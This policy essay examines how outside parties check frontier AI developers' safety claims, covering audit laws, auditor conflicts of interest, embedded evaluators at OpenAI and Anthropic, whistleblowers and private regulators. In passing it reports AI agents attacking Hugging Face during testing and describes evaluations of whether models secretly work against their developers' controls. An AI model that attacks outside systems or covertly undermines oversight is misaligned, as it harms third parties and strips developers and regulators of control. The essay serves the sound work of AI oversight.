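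The law firm Cooley (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The requirement improves on California's law because an auditor will check every year whether a developer skipped a test. Under California's law, the attorney general may need a tip from an employee to find out.

In a compulsory audit, the auditor will still be comparing the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. Specific promises are much easier to audit than vague ones, so compulsory audits give developers another reason to be vague. Auditors could limit this by treating a vague promise as a "material gap" in the framework, if the law lets them interpret that phrase so broadly.

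The maximum penalties are also small, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), which may be less than a thorough audit costs. Still, a developer is more likely to commission a cheap, superficial audit than to skip it, because the report must be made public and its absence would probably be noticed.

There may also be too few people qualified to do the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

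California has started to regulate AI auditors. Under AB 1405, approved in September 2026, the state must set up a public register of them by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that state law requires for AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. But SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to be audited, so the register will have little effect on them unless California adds that requirement.

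### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays them, so they may want to keep its business. If an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for ten years, a damning report could cost the firm $20 million.

The auditor's staff may also hope to work for the developer. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or negotiating a job with the company only while they take part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. A more general rule also excludes auditors whose relationship with a company could reasonably be expected to impair their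 independence.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

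Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how well random assignment or central payment would work without the repeat measurements.

A government could quite easily copy the payment scheme for AI by charging developers a levy and paying auditors from it. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations have the skills and developers worry that their secrets will reach rivals. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the smoke again, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's controls are adequate. Regulators could at least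 have a second team rerun specific tests on the same model with the same tools.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

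Evaluators who aren't paid by the developer avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time. They also need other funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for this work and said evaluators needed a viable business model.

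### What METR learned by invitation

In August 2026 the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published findings about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had let them investigate. To investigate such an incident, METR wants to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Almost all of this material belongs to the developer.

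Because OpenAI consented to METR's investigation, the public had an outside account of the attack within weeks. The AI Office, which has legal powers, was still asking OpenAI in November how many incidents it had had. However, the attack was already public when METR investigated it, so OpenAI had less to lose by cooperating than if it had been secret.

Anthropic gave METR broader access from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for new dangers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

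METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for one of its models. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which an outsider testing only public models would have missed.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little thought into them and partly because one person's speed isn't the same as the whole company's.

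Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

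That is a reasonable argument against public disclosure, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator in confidence. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A review that a developer consents to can therefore still be critical. However, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR can't overrule it.

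### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months rather than testing a model from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The companies then tried to control what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without it. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

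On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It is doubtful that Accenture meets that standard, because it has a joint business with Anthropic.

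OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

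The conditions are stricter than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the accidents of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

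Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If someone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend to save computing power. If Apollo finds a gap in the logs, it can report what happened. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

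Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised evaluators' lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. OpenAI replied that such evaluations had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

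OpenAI's caution about secrets is understandable, and even its limited terms let evaluators see training data and unfinished models that they couldn't reach through an API. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has also promised Apollo not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord but falls short of Altman's promise. Critics could spot the shortfall within days because "employee-like access" is fairly specific, whereas the accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator.

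Publishing a report isn't enough to make a model safer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. For example, the terms Transluce has described give it no power to delay a release.

### Employees and incident reports

Employees already have access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. They may know that a manager shortened a test or ignored a warning, which a final report would barely show. A government can set up a channel for such tips cheaply, as the AI Office has done. But employees can report only what they notice and understand, and they risk their careers by doing so. Confidentiality offers them limited protection if only a few people knew about the problem.

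A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to talk to outside evaluators, even when their company has invited them in. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account.

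The public can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the firings. The law might not help such employees much, because California's special protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators. Legislators could close this gap by extending the protections to reports made to evaluators the developer has let in.

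When the protections do apply, employees can enforce them without waiting for the state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Illinois gives developers additional duties to maintain internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A duty to report incidents makes the company responsible for disclosing them, instead of relying on an employee to come forward. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer pays for its own monitoring, and officials need no access to its systems. However, the duty fails if the developer never notices the incident or decides it doesn't meet the legal definition.

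Regulators can learn more from these reports by comparing them with other evidence. If a developer reports two incidents in a year and an embedded evaluator finds ten similar cases in the logs, officials know to question either the developer's monitoring or its honesty.

### What public agencies can check themselves

A public agency with legal powers, such as the AI Office, can check a developer's claims without being invited. It can read trade secrets without publishing them, so secrecy would be no reason to withhold from officials the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report. Taxpayers can fund the work, or the state can charge developers for it, as New York will.

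The main constraint is staff. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two years of one person's work, to investigate a few questions. If the AI Office did something similar at six developers every year, it would need 12 full-time specialists. That is about a third of the roughly 35 people whom Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counted in its enforcement work, and those 35 also have to read model reports, answer companies and prepare legal cases.

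The AI Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but the most experienced ones may already work inside the developers it wants to examine. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access to OpenAI might be reluctant to help build a case against the company. Public agencies therefore need at least some technical staff of their own, even if they contract out most of the work.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical expertise than its American counterpart, but it has no legal right of access to models. Developers can refuse to give it one, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, so the institute is in much the same position as a private evaluator.

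### Private regulators

Some people think governments will never hire enough experts and should authorise private bodies to do the checking. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers could join such a body voluntarily. It would verify that they met a heightened standard of care, and in return they would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

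For example, if a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't win damages from the developer just by showing that the developer should have had better safeguards. The protection wouldn't cover an attack by the developer's own agents during testing, because no customer would have misused the model.

Ball wants these bodies to oversee the whole company rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and fixed thresholds can miss new methods. For instance, some thresholds based on the size of a model's initial training didn't capture reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from later training. A private body might adapt to these changes faster than a legislature could. It could also pass safety information between rivals who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

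Unlike Thomas's plan for a single compulsory body, Ball's would let several bodies compete. They could try different methods, and developers might get better audits at a lower price. But developers will be tempted to choose the most lenient body. Suppose the legal protection is worth $60 million a year to a developer, and a strict body requires $40 million of safety work while a lenient one requires $10 million. Both offer the same protection, so the developer saves $30 million by choosing the lenient body, and the strict one loses business.

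Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it, but any safeguard would need officials who can tell a lenient body from an efficient one. That takes some of the expertise that private regulation is supposed to make unnecessary. Customers and insurers might favour developers certified by strict bodies, but they would also have trouble telling which bodies are strict.

California considered a version of this bargain in SB 813. The bill's source was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Under an early draft, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model. An injured person could still have won by proving otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption.

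The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to use one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

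The designated organisations can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an organisation could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. Each organisation proposes its own tests and methods and must report on them to the state every year. The agency must write procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or fail to follow appropriate standards.

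Removing the presumption that protects certified developers in court reduces the danger of a race to the bottom, because a lenient certificate then gives less protection. It also removes most of a developer's reason to seek a strict one. Legislators could restore the presumption once the state has shown that it can reject weak auditors, preferably with a minimum set of tests that every auditor has to run. If they restored it earlier, a victim might have to overcome a certificate from an auditor the developer chose for being lenient.
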